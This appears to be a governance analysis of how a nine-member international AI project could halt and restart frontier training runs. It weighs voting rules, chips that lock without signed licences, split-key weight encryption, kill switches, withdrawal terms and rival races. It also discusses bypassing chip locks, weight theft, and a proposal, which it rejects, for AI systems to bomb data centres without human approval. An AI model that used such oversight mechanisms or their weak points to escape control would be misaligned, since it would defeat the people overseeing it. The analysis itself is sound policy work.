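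Factories that copied the cord without Toyota's response to pulls did not get the same effect. Press reports in the 2000s said that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's Kentucky plant and twice a week at a Ford truck plant in Michigan. The two plants had different faults, so these figures don't measure how many warnings Ford missed, but they suggest that workers may rarely use a cord even when one is installed.

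Governments may also stay silent because each hopes that another will act and take the blame. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that all *n* members of a project know that a run is dangerous. Each would be *L* better off if somebody halted it, but whoever halts it loses *c* through damaged relations. If they act independently and all follow the same strategy, the probability that nobody acts is (*c*/*L*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). With *c* = 5 and *L* = 50, a single member would always act. With two members, nobody acts 1% of the time, and with nine, 7.5% of the time.

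The earlier calculation for nine independent members gave a missed-halt rate of 0.03% when any one member can stop the work, but it assumed that a member which recognises a danger will say so. If reluctance can keep even nine fully informed members silent in 7.5% of cases, it may matter far more than errors in testing. Talking to each other could help members agree who will act, but it could also make matters worse if the host state uses those conversations to find out who is wavering.

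### Safeguards and what they cost

A treaty can require a halting member to state its grounds in writing and name the test result, incident or observed behaviour that worries it. This does little to stop a determined extortionist, because a frontier model nearly always has some imperfect result to cite, but it lets other members see when a demand has nothing to do with the stated danger. The burden on honest members is small if they may give the details later. A government whose warning comes from a spy inside a rival laboratory might otherwise stay silent to protect the source, so the treaty should allow a first halt of forty-eight hours on a bare statement of concern, followed by a confidential statement of the details.

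Requiring a second member to extend a halt deters extortion much more. It limits what one member can sell, and it lets the others bargain with either of two supporters. How well this works depends on how long the first member can halt the project alone. Cutting that period from thirty days to seven reduces the price in the worked example from about 204 to 47.5. But the evaluators in the sample clause have twenty-one days to report, and an honest member may have no evidence to persuade a second one before then. Setting the period at twenty-one days would put the price at about 143. Drafters who want a shorter period need faster tests, or they will lose the most valuable warnings, which come from the member with different information.

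Expert review can shorten a false halt without shortening an honest one. Suppose a panel reports after seven days and can end any halt it judges to be a pretext. If it recognises 80% of pretexts, such halts last 11.6 days on average, and the price falls from 204 to about 79. If it also mistakes 10% of honest halts for pretexts, those halts end after a week. The panel should therefore decide only whether a competent evaluator could reasonably have been worried, and the restart rule should settle whether the model is safe. Members would hesitate to raise an uncertain alarm if being wrong counted as bad faith.

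Making the halting member share the cost of delay is a poor safeguard against halting for leverage. In the worked example, total losses are 105 a week. If the treaty splits these equally among the nine members, the halting member's loss rises from 5 to 11.7, but the price of a restart falls only from 47.5 to 40.8. The price reaches zero only when the halting member bears half the losses, or 52.5.

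The effect on honest alarms is much larger. In the volunteer's dilemma, the extra 6.7 raises the chance that all nine members stay silent from 7.5% to about 19%. If the halting member had to bear half of the losses, it would lose 52.5 in total by halting, more than the 50 it gains from stopping the danger, so nobody would halt.

A fine works better if it applies only to halts the panel judges to be pretexts. With the same panel, a fine of 60 would cost an extortionist 48 on average, slightly more than the 47.5 it hoped to collect for a week's halt. Because the panel makes mistakes, an honest member would expect to pay 6, which would raise the chance that every member stays silent to about 18%. If the panel wrongly condemned only 2% of honest halts, that chance would be about 10%. A project should not introduce fines until it has reason to believe its panel is that accurate.

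Limiting repeat halts also limits each member's leverage. With two halts a year, a member acting alone could use no more than sixty days of delay as leverage. But it might then save its halts for a more serious occasion, or have none left when one arises. Professional tennis had a similar problem with electronic reviews of line calls, and solved it by deducting only unsuccessful challenges from a player's allowance. A project could likewise count toward the limit only the halts that its panel has judged to be pretexts. The sample clause already requires new evidence before a member can halt the same run again, which prevents repeat halts over the same result.

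Of the safeguards, a ban on linked demands gives honest members the least to fear, since they want only the danger removed. The treaty could say that, in return for lifting a halt, a member may ask only for changes to the halted work, its safeguards or its testing. By analogy, this rule would have allowed Turkey's demand about the PKK but not the one about fighter jets. The ban should bind the members that pay as well as the member making the demand, because Germany's threat over the budget was also linkage.

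A ban would be hard to enforce because governments can make demands in private and deliver the reward months later under another name. It would not stop the trade that Aarne and Petrie fear, of chip updates for technology, if nobody wrote the bargain down. It could still help officials refuse such demands. A ban would also rule out some useful bargains, such as paying a small member for losses it would have suffered if a halted deployment had gone ahead, so the treaty should allow exceptions that all members approve in public.

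None of these rules gives a frightened official the confidence to act. A project could borrow from factory practice by making a member's first step a request for joint review, which would pause the run for a day while evaluators from other states investigate. Evaluators would treat frequent requests as normal. The project could also give a different member each month the duty to request a review whenever a listed test fails. This would weaken the volunteer's dilemma, because everybody would know whose turn it was.

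### The case for some leverage

Some people would object that these safeguards protect the strong from the weak. If one state owns most of the chips and employs most of the engineers, the others may be able to win better safety or a fair share of the benefits only by making delay expensive. The Oxford experiment supports this objection, since students with a veto almost always received at least 30%, while majorities usually left somebody with nothing.

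Even a weak veto may reassure a small member. In the bargaining experiment *Why do People Veto?* (2000), the people making offers feared stronger vetoes, but the people receiving them cared only about having a veto, not how strong it was. If governments felt the same way, small members might accept a right to delay work for three weeks instead of a right to stop it for good. But drafters can't count on this, because governments have lawyers who can explain the difference.

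A member without a veto can still have leverage. Belgium held most of the frozen Russian assets and feared retaliation if the EU used them for a loan. A majority could have overruled Belgium, but the other members chose joint borrowing instead, which Dimitri Spieker, a legal scholar quoted by the Max Planck Society, calls solidarity. Belgium had allies and was central to the plan, so a small state with neither advantage might be overruled.

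Small members also do better to bargain over expansion than to halt a run. If expansion needs everyone's consent, each member can ask for a share of the revenue, access to the model or stricter safeguards before it votes. The project continues at its authorised size while they negotiate, and nobody has to pretend that a test has failed. If a member halts a run to gain leverage, the others become less likely to believe the next alarm.

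That leverage disappears once the members have approved the last expansion they need. A large state could promise its partners access to the finished model and then withhold it, and a halt would be the partners' only means of pressure. Drafters who ban linked demands should therefore provide another remedy for broken promises, such as arbitration with a short deadline, or require each share of the benefits to be delivered before the vote on the next expansion.

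## Enforcing halts and dealing with members who leave

A government that hosts a data centre can ignore a halt order. Its police guard the building, and its engineers may think the other members are wrong. If the treaty is the only safeguard, the others can protest, withhold money or leave. Some designs would make defiance harder by building the vote into the chips or the model's encryption, so that work stops unless enough members keep authorising it.

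### Chips that count signatures

The most detailed of these designs is the flexHEG, the secure processor that Aarne and Petrie would attach to each AI chip. It relies on digital signatures. A state signs a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. The system would work as follows:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of the approving states in the processor.
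2. The approvers agree on a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and each of them signs it.
3. The chip's owner installs the file. The processor checks the signatures and rejects the file if one is missing.
4. The file states its own lifetime, perhaps one month for early versions and three months later on. A clock in the device counts down.
5. Before time runs out, the approvers sign new rules. If they cannot agree, a smaller number of them, perhaps a majority, can extend the old ones.
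6. If neither file arrives, the chip locks or falls back to a restricted set of uses.

The last step can happen without anyone ordering a halt, because a missing signature has the same effect on the chip whether the government refuses to sign or is in the middle of a cabinet crisis.

The number of signatures on new rules corresponds to the scaling threshold, *p*, when those rules allow larger runs. Let *e* be the number needed for an extension. As with any work that needs constant reauthorisation,

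*s* = *n* − *e* + 1.

If locked chips accept an ordinary extension, the restart threshold, *r*, equals *e*. For nine members:

| Signatures needed to extend (*e*) | Members needed to stop work (*s*) | If seven governments sign and two are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | Chips lock |
| 7 | 3 | Work continues |
| 5 | 5 | Work continues |
| 1 | 9 | Work continues |

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every member must sign new rules but a majority can extend old ones, so a nine-member project has *p* = 9, *s* = 5 and *r* = 5. Majority extension prevents a single signatory from blocking the use of every chip to extract concessions, but also from halting a run that alarms it.

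### One member's halt, with a time limit

A project can have both protections if its chips require fewer signatures as a halt goes on. Suppose training chips need a new licence every day, signed by all nine members. Any member can then stop the run within a day by not signing. The chips count the days since the last full licence and accept eight signatures from day 30, seven from day 60 and five from day 90. Prolonging the halt then takes two, three and five members respectively, as in the sample restart clause.

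Silence would still have a different effect under the clause than on the chips. If a government says nothing by day 90, its silence helps to end the halt under the clause, but the chips stay locked until enough governments sign. If only four governments respond and all four want to restart, the halt ends under the treaty but the chips stay locked. The project's secretariat could hold a spare key and sign for members that have neither signed nor objected, but whoever controlled the secretariat could then misuse the key to restart a run.

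Daily licences are also fragile. If each government fails to deliver its signature one day in a thousand, nine governments will cause about three accidental stops a year. Longer licences would cause fewer, but a member that withheld its signature after an alarming test result would have to wait longer for the run to stop. Members could also be allowed to send a signed stop order that takes effect at once. The host could block the order by unplugging a cable, but the licence would still expire. A project could use stop orders for speed and expiring licences in case the host blocks the orders.

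Chips can count signatures and computing operations much more easily than they can detect danger. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip enforcing safety rules on its own would need a program that could identify dangerous computations, even though the harm often depends on what people do with the result. They suggest combining simple bans with an expectation that developers share verifiable test results. The sample clause sets a stricter condition for restarting a model that has failed a test, so the evaluators would need their own key.

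### Stopping research without stopping services

Aarne and Petrie's alternative is to accept that any signatory can stop frontier research, provided that deployed services continue. This depends on the fallback in step 6. For example, a chip whose permission had expired might confirm that it belonged to a small cluster with a slow network connection, then allow any computation that such a cluster could run. Aarne and Petrie compare the fallback to a bill of rights because it limits what the signatories can forbid.

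With a good fallback, the project might not need extensions, since letting a permission expire would no longer shut down hospitals or banks. Aarne and Petrie still expect major states to reject a rule that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. Reducing the number of required signatures over time would partly address that objection. Until a working fallback exists, a project could run its services on separate chips with longer licences.

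### Cheating, and what is still missing

A signatory might agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. To prevent this, chips could report which rules they were using and block any return to an earlier version. A cheating state could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit, but the others could then refuse to license those chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state cannot approve two sets of rules for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

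Members also need to trust the hardware. If two blocs distrust each other, each could supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different answers. Sabotaging one processor could then lock the device but could not loosen the rules. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If a thousand devices are compromised and inspectors test one in every thousand devices, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad one. But a spy may need only one compromised device to steal a model, and the same inspection would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

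Much of this had not been built when Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025. Companies already sold security processors and tamper-resistant cases, but mostly for commercial uses where attackers are weaker than governments. An internationally trusted design, supervised factories and a body to run the system did not yet exist. Aarne and Petrie thought the protective enclosure might need a completely new design and expected early versions to lack the fallback, but they thought a basic version could spread relatively quickly. Separate technology for monitoring data centres was also unfinished in July 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimated that it would take one to two years to prepare.

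### Split weights and kill switches

Forethought would build a similar voting rule into the encryption of the model's weights, if that proves technically feasible. Each of nine founders would hold a share of the decryption key, and six would have to cooperate to decrypt the weights. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a random polynomial of degree five and gives each founder one point on its curve. Any six points are enough to recover the curve and therefore the key, but five reveal nothing about the key.

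Four founders could therefore keep a stored model locked, and the United States could not open it alone even if it seized every data centre. But the split does little to stop a run already under way, because ordinary chips need readable weights to train or run the model. Once the founders unlock the weights, the host may also be able to copy them.

A kill switch, by contrast, stops the computers but leaves the weights intact, so anyone with a readable copy can continue elsewhere. Forethought does not specify whether one founder's leader could use the switch alone. If so, the two devices would work well together, with the switch making *s* = 1 and the split weights making *r* = 6, provided that the project encrypted the unfinished model as soon as the run stopped and kept no other copy.

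Both systems need a plan for departures. If three founders leave with their parts of the key, all six remaining founders must agree to unlock the model, so each gains a veto. If a fourth leaves, nobody can unlock it. The remaining members should therefore encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy the old copies before a departure takes effect.

The chips pose a harder problem because, if every approver must sign new rules, a departing approver would have to sign the file that removes it. The first set of rules should therefore let the remaining members replace the key of a state that has left.

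### How much notice a leaver should give

If a treaty says nothing about leaving, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, as Finke explains. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but thinks one likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Members would then be arguing about whether they could leave when they most wanted to.

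An explicit right to leave does not prevent every dispute. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states withdraw after extraordinary events, but the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from his proposed treaty limiting frontier AI. He imagines an outsider that has bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre was twelve months, but the fastest-built frontier facility to date had taken about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to act by the time the outsider could finish. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

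Finke's figure depends on construction times staying the same and on members having no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's growth. If members could monitor chips well enough to see a rival coming a year ahead, they could safely require longer notice.

A joint project has a second reason to choose a notice period of at least four months. Under the sample restart clause, halts end by default on day 90, so a member that gives notice when a halt begins would still belong to the project when it ends. The member could not escape an ordinary halt by leaving, but it could prepare for one by giving notice beforehand. If a member withdraws its notice and later gives notice again, the period should start from the beginning. Otherwise, a member could serve most of the period, withdraw its notice, and later leave after serving only the remainder.

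### What a rival gains while the project stands still

Estimates from 2026 put the United States ahead of China by around seven months (Finke) or perhaps eight (the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*). The lead changes quickly and depends on which models and abilities people compare, so drafters should also consider a smaller lead.

If a project leads by *G* months and halts for *h* months, and its rival keeps advancing at a fraction *f* of its normal speed, the lead that remains is

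*G* − *fh*.

If the rival does not slow down, a ninety-day halt reduces a seven-month lead to four months, and a second halt in the same year reduces it to one. A project with a three-month lead would lose all of it in the first halt.

But the rival may slow down too if it depends on copying the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, told 80,000 Hours that Chinese companies get many of their core ideas from American ones, through public releases, leaks and training on the outputs of American models. He also assumes extensive spying. He concludes that slowing American progress may be the most effective way to slow Chinese progress, though he describes these ideas as tentative. If the rival's speed falls by half during a ninety-day halt, the leader loses one and a half months of its lead instead of three. This benefit would shrink as the rival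 caught up and had less to copy.

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. By that estimate, hidden chips are a minor threat during a ninety-day halt but a serious one during a twenty-year pause.

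### When leaving would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask when a state would stay in an agreement. Two powers can cooperate or secretly defect, and once one detects the other's defection, both race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *d* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the probability that the first defector wins if it does not. Cooperation is stable if

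*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, and the race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. A state then defects only if it thinks its chance of winning exceeds about 74%. If others detect defection quickly, that chance should stay close to 50%.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Chance of catastrophe (*d*) | Chance of winning above which defection pays |
|---|---|---|
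| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, a state would defect even if defecting gave it no advantage. Defection is never worthwhile if *d* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is 33% when *U* is 1.5 and 50% when *U* is 2. Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/*U*, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*.

Their choice of 1.5 is a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping what it had would value winning at about 1, and one that valued every additional resource equally might value it at 2 to 10. For the risk of catastrophe, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

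The model probably overstates how stable cooperation is, because its payoff for defeat by a rival is no higher than its payoff for annihilation. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%.

A leader is also harder to persuade to join. A state with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing in the main example, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the others offered concessions that made membership worth more than 1.08. The same arithmetic applies to a member deciding whether to leave during a halt. A notice period helps by giving the other members time to prepare, which lowers the leaver's chance of winning.

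Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable than one that uses chip locks, although it could collapse more suddenly. If members only monitor one another, all can resume unrestricted work as soon as they detect cheating. If their chips are locked, a state that has secretly defeated its own lock can race ahead while the others are still working out how to remove theirs. A project that uses locks should decide in advance how honest members could unlock their chips quickly after a proven breach.

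### Plan A's switches and the fear of using them

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China slow the improvement of AI algorithms but keep building chips. If their deal failed, this extra computing power would make the race much faster than before. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that each side should therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could require a regular code from the rival to keep working. The two powers could also build data centres in third countries, where a rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of world war. For example, American data centres could be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

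He wants destruction to be very costly for the side that carries it out. Governments might threaten it over tariffs if it cost them little. But it has to be possible, because otherwise the other states could not stop a power that began a dangerous race to superintelligence. With a high cost, states should use the switch only against dangers they fear more than severe economic damage.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the cost could prevent a state from using the switch. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state would have to detect a violation, decide what to do and destroy the data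 centres before the explosion finished.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is discouraging. A nuclear power refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. By the same logic, China would refrain from destroying American data centres because it would lose its own, so an American violation might go unpunished. Mutual destruction would also put China further behind, because the plan leaves each country with a reserve of older chips that its rival cannot destroy, and China's reserve is small. Forethought calculates that China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

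Kokotajlo accepts much of this objection. If an American company had a plausible but uncertain safety case, he told 80,000 Hours, other governments might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres". He replies that they would hold back only if they thought the risk was fairly low, and that the world would have gained several years to examine the evidence. He worries most that regulators will misjudge the evidence, but he thinks any plan to build superintelligence would carry that risk. His reply is a reasonable argument for preferring his plan to an unregulated race, but it does not show that the switch would deter a state whose rivals were unsure whether its safety case was sound.

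Forethought suggests two remedies. One is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy, so an automatic trigger is a poor choice here. The other is to limit the construction of chips and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly, which would leave less computing power for a sudden race. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but prefers more chips, because people can destroy chips but cannot uninvent algorithms, and because some safer methods may need much more computing power.

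### Disagreements too small for the switch

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for describing in detail how states could destroy each other's computing power but not how they would settle disputes before resorting to that. In an episode the plan sets in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten each other and shout until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

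The essay argues that international agreements usually exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, and that governments would want to know the procedure before giving a rival power over their economies. In the comments, its author adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but the warning of an AI danger might be a disagreement among experts. A state might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI danger, such as its own economy depending less on AI than its rival's.

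One of the plan's authors replied in the same discussion that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought that openness about research, combined with the mutual threat, would still be a large improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure could itself stop governments from signing. The essay also acknowledges that a procedure is hard to find because one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

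A joint project with nine members has more room for compromise than two rivals do. In the 2031 example, one member could halt the disputed training run, evaluators could test the model, and the number of members needed to keep the run halted could rise over ninety days, all without anyone having to threaten the rest of the AI industry.

### When others will believe a halt

A threat to stop work is believable only if the government making it would be willing to carry it out. Suppose a state would lose 40 units of value if it destroyed both sides' data centres, and 100 if a rival succeeded in a dangerous race. The state would gain by destroying the data centres only if it thought the rival had more than a 40% chance of success. If a thirty-day lock would also stop the rival and the state would lose only 1 unit by using it, the lock is worth using at any chance above 1%. While the evidence is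 still uncertain, governments are therefore much more likely to use a small, reversible stop than a destructive one.

A mild response has to be likely to deter anyone, however. Suppose a member would gain 30 from an unauthorised run if nobody responded. If a response would deny it that gain and cost it another 10, the threat deters it only if it thinks a response is more than 75% likely. If the response would cost it 100 instead of 10, a likelihood of just over 23% is enough. Expiring licences make a mild response more likely, because a leader who might not dare to order an attack on a data centre can respond by not renewing a licence.

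This works only while the member cannot bypass the lock. If it has disabled the locks on its chips, or has a readable copy of the weights and enough computing power elsewhere, the others must again rely on sanctions or force.

Locks on the project's own chips can't stop an outsider. Members with a seven-month lead can still credibly promise to halt for ninety days. But if their lead is only three months and a rival is working at full speed, they will be under pressure to restart before the evaluators have finished, unless the rival has agreed to stop too.

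## Testing a draft rule on a nine-member project

Nine members could adopt a rule as short as this one, in which every number is an illustration:

1. Any member may halt work by written order to the director. The order names the work to stop, the danger, and the test or change that would settle the matter.
2. The halt ends after seven days unless a second member declares in writing that the danger deserves investigation. It then lasts until day 30, provided that at least two members still support it.
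3. On day 30 work resumes at the scale authorised before the halt, unless five members vote to continue the halt for thirty more days. They may renew it in the same way.
4. If the standing evaluators certify that the model fails a test in Annex B, work resumes only when eight members agree.
5. A member that does not reply by a deadline counts as not supporting the halt.
6. No member may halt the same work again without new evidence. In return for lifting a halt, a member may ask only for changes to that work, its safeguards or its testing.
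7. A halt does not prevent the director from closing connections, cancelling passwords, preserving records or running the services in Annex C.
8. Expansion needs six yes votes and no veto. A no vote is not a veto.

A lone member can hold up the project for seven days here, instead of the thirty in the sample restart clause, so it has less to bargain with. It also has less time to gather evidence, so the second member need only agree that the danger deserves investigation, not that it exists.

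The first paragraph of the draft rule follows *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), which recommends that emergency orders to stop AI systems give reasons, expire unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. Drafters will find little to copy in existing law. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping. None settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

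Under paragraph 5 of the sample clause, work stays stopped for the first week even if nobody replies. After that, silence counts in favour of resuming, so an absent government cannot prolong a halt. The first-week rule resembles a British railway practice that Perez recounts. Small explosive charges clipped to the rail warned drivers of an obstruction, and a driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

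### Four rules for the same nine members

The sample clause is a fuller version of rule B in this comparison:

- Rule A: one member can halt work, and all nine must agree to restart it.
- Rule B: one member can halt work for seven days, and a second must join to extend the halt to thirty.
- Rule C: five members must agree to halt work, and the halt lasts as long as five support it.
- Rule D: Forethought's plan, with votes weighted by shareholding and kill switches for the founders.

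To test Rule D, we first need to work out the voting shares. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders a combined 15%. It reserves 10% for all countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals. If every share carries a vote, the United States can pass or block any ordinary decision alone.

A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes, or 66.7%. The nine founders together hold 67%, which is enough by a third of a percentage point. If one of the smaller founders with an average holding of 1.9% votes no, the rest need support from outside the group. A major decision also needs the support of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so any four can block it, even four smaller founders with average holdings that total only 7.5% of the votes. The United States can block a major decision alone,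 because the others cannot reach two-thirds of the votes without it.

Deployment is a major decision. If withdrawing a released model also counts as a deployment decision, four founders could keep a dangerous model in use.

Companies and individuals may buy shares but cannot vote, and this matters more than it seems to. Forethought's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, which suggests that it counts percentages out of all shares. If the project instead counts only shares that carry votes, the American percentage rises as companies buy in:

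| Who holds the 23% for sale | Shares that carry votes | US share of votes | All founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Half countries, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Companies only | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies only, and the reserved 10% carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

The United States holds 52% of the shares. If 22% of the shares carry no vote, it reaches two-thirds alone, since 52 is two-thirds of 78. Forethought would sell the 23% in stages, so if unsold shares also carry no vote, the United States would start above the threshold. Under the main plan, it would still need five other founders to agree. The draft treaty omits that condition, so the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

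A cap on votes would prevent this. Forethought notes that the permanent agreements for Intelsat, which took effect in 1973, limited the United States to 40% of the votes however much it used the system. Under the same cap, the United States could block major decisions but would need allies to pass even ordinary ones.

The founders' other protection is the kill switch. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the project's chips and can destroy only those. If, for example, the eight smaller founders owned half the chips in equal shares, one alarmed founder could remove a sixteenth of the computing power. That would slow a training run but might not stop it.

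### Days lost and dangers missed

Suppose the project reviews its work ten times a year and halts last thirty days unless the rule ends them sooner. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that each member wrongly calls for a halt in 2% of reviews of safe work and overlooks 40% of dangers. These numbers are illustrative, and so are the results.

Under rule A, 16.6% of reviews of safe work end in a false halt, so the project loses 10 × 16.6% × 30, or about 50 days a year. Under rule B, just as many false halts begin, but in 15.3% of reviews only one member objects and the halt ends after a week. In the other 1.3%, a second member joins and the halt lasts 30 days. The project therefore loses 10 × (15.3% × 7 + 1.3% × 30), or about 15 days a year.

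| Rule | Days lost a year to false halts | Dangerous runs that continue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.03% |
| B | 15 | 0.03% during the first week, 0.4% after it |
| C | Almost none | 26.7% |
| D, by vote | 6 | 40% |
| D, if any founder can use the switch alone | 50 | 0.03% |

When halts are ordinary business, only the American vote matters, so rule D by vote has the same error rates as a single member. The last row assumes that the switch only pauses the chips. If it destroys them, each false alarm could delay the project by at least four months, the fastest construction time that Finke reports for a frontier data centre, and the project would lose about 200 days a year.

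Rule B has no provision for day 31, so the sample clause lets work resume unless five members object or the model fails a test. If, for illustration, the tests independently miss 20% of dangers, about 5.6% of dangerous runs would have resumed by day 30.

The 50-day figure for rule A is optimistic because it depends on all nine members agreeing to restart on day 30. If they vote once a month and each approves a safe restart 95% of the time, the average halt lasts 48 days and the project loses 79 days a year. If one member refuses at the first two votes and agrees at the third, every halt lasts 90 days and the project loses about 150 days a year. If one member never agrees, the first false halt ends the project. With evenly spaced reviews, the project would then lose an average of 181 days in the first year, and there would be an 84% chance that work had stopped for good by the end of that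 year.

Other assumptions change the comparison as follows, again as illustrations. The figures for missed dangers under rule B apply after the first week.

| Changed assumption | A | B | C | D, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 1% of reviews | 26 days | 7 days | Almost none | 3 days |
| False alarms in 5% of reviews | 111 days | 42 days | Almost none | 15 days |
| Each member overlooks 20% of dangers | Under 0.001% missed | 0.002% missed | 2.0% missed | 20% missed |
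| Each member overlooks 60% of dangers | 1.0% missed | 7.1% missed | 73.3% missed | 60% missed |
| Half of each member's misses come from a shared evaluation | 20.0% missed | 20.0% missed | 23.9% missed | 40% missed |
| All errors come from one shared evaluation | 6 days, 40% missed | 6 days, 40% missed | 6 days, 40% missed | 6 days, 40% missed |

In the last row the voting rule makes no difference, because all nine governments are right or wrong together.

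When members judge independently, rule B is usually the best choice. If one review in a hundred concerns dangerous work, rule B is better than rule C as long as a missed halt is at least as bad as losing a year and a half of work. Rule A is better than rule B only if a missed halt is at least as bad as losing about 270 years of work. People who expect extinction would consider it that bad, but few governments would. The 270-year threshold falls to about six months if eight members share one evaluation and the ninth runs its own tests, each with the same error rates as before, because an alarm from the ninth member alone is then much stronger evidence of danger. Rule B gives the ninth member a week to persuade one other government, and if it succeeds, rules A and B do equally well.

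### Four incidents

Error rates don't account for strategy or speed. Suppose the project meets four hypothetical incidents, the first two of which appeared earlier. In the first, a disputed test, one member objects, four governments doubt the result and four are undecided. The second is the ten-hour theft of the model's weights. In the third, a member halts a run to win a trade concession, and in the fourth, a rival catches up while work is stopped.

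| Incident | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed test result | The objector stops the run that day. Without agreement, it never restarts. | The objector stops the run that day. It resumes on day 7, or on day 30 if a second member joins. | The objector needs all four undecided members. Until they agree, the run continues. | The US can stop the run that day. Any other founder must persuade the US or use a switch, or the run continues. |
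| Trade concession | Any member can stop work that day and keep it stopped until paid. | Any member can stop work that day, but only for a week without a partner. | No member can stop work alone, so it continues. | The US can stop work by vote that day and keep it stopped. Others need a switch. |
| Rival catching up | All nine must agree to restart. One refusal keeps work stopped. | Work resumes on day 7 or day 30 without a vote. | Work resumes as soon as fewer than five support the halt. | The US can restart by vote that day, unless a founder has used a switch. |
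| Stolen weights | Any member can stop training, but the copying continues. | As under A | Five members can stop training, but the copying continues. | A switch may stop the copying if it also disables the storage servers. Otherwise it continues. |

### The disputed test

Under rules A and C, the default decides this disagreement, so the objector need not prove its case under A and the doubters need not answer it under C. Rule B at least requires the objector to seek support, but it has only one week to do so, and repeating the test may take three. If no undecided government joins the objector within that week, the run resumes before anyone knows which side was right.

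*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence for settling such disputes by retesting. It simulates parties that share a decision-making model and vote on corrections to it. When the parties had unreliable data, one that was wrong vetoed the right correction in 32 of 200 cases. Majority voting instead let two parties pass a change that harmed only the third. Another rule, under which a veto stood only if an independent laboratory had measured the disputed cases again, resolved the conflicts. But the simulated laboratory always had the true answer, which real evaluators of frontier models lack.

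Members should choose the tests before they need them. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) studied a sample of working papers from the Antarctic Treaty system, which decides by consensus. Members adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of new proposals. New proposals may be more contentious. Even so, a government that proposes a new kind of test during a halt should expect more difficulty getting it adopted than one that proposes an update to a test already in the annex.

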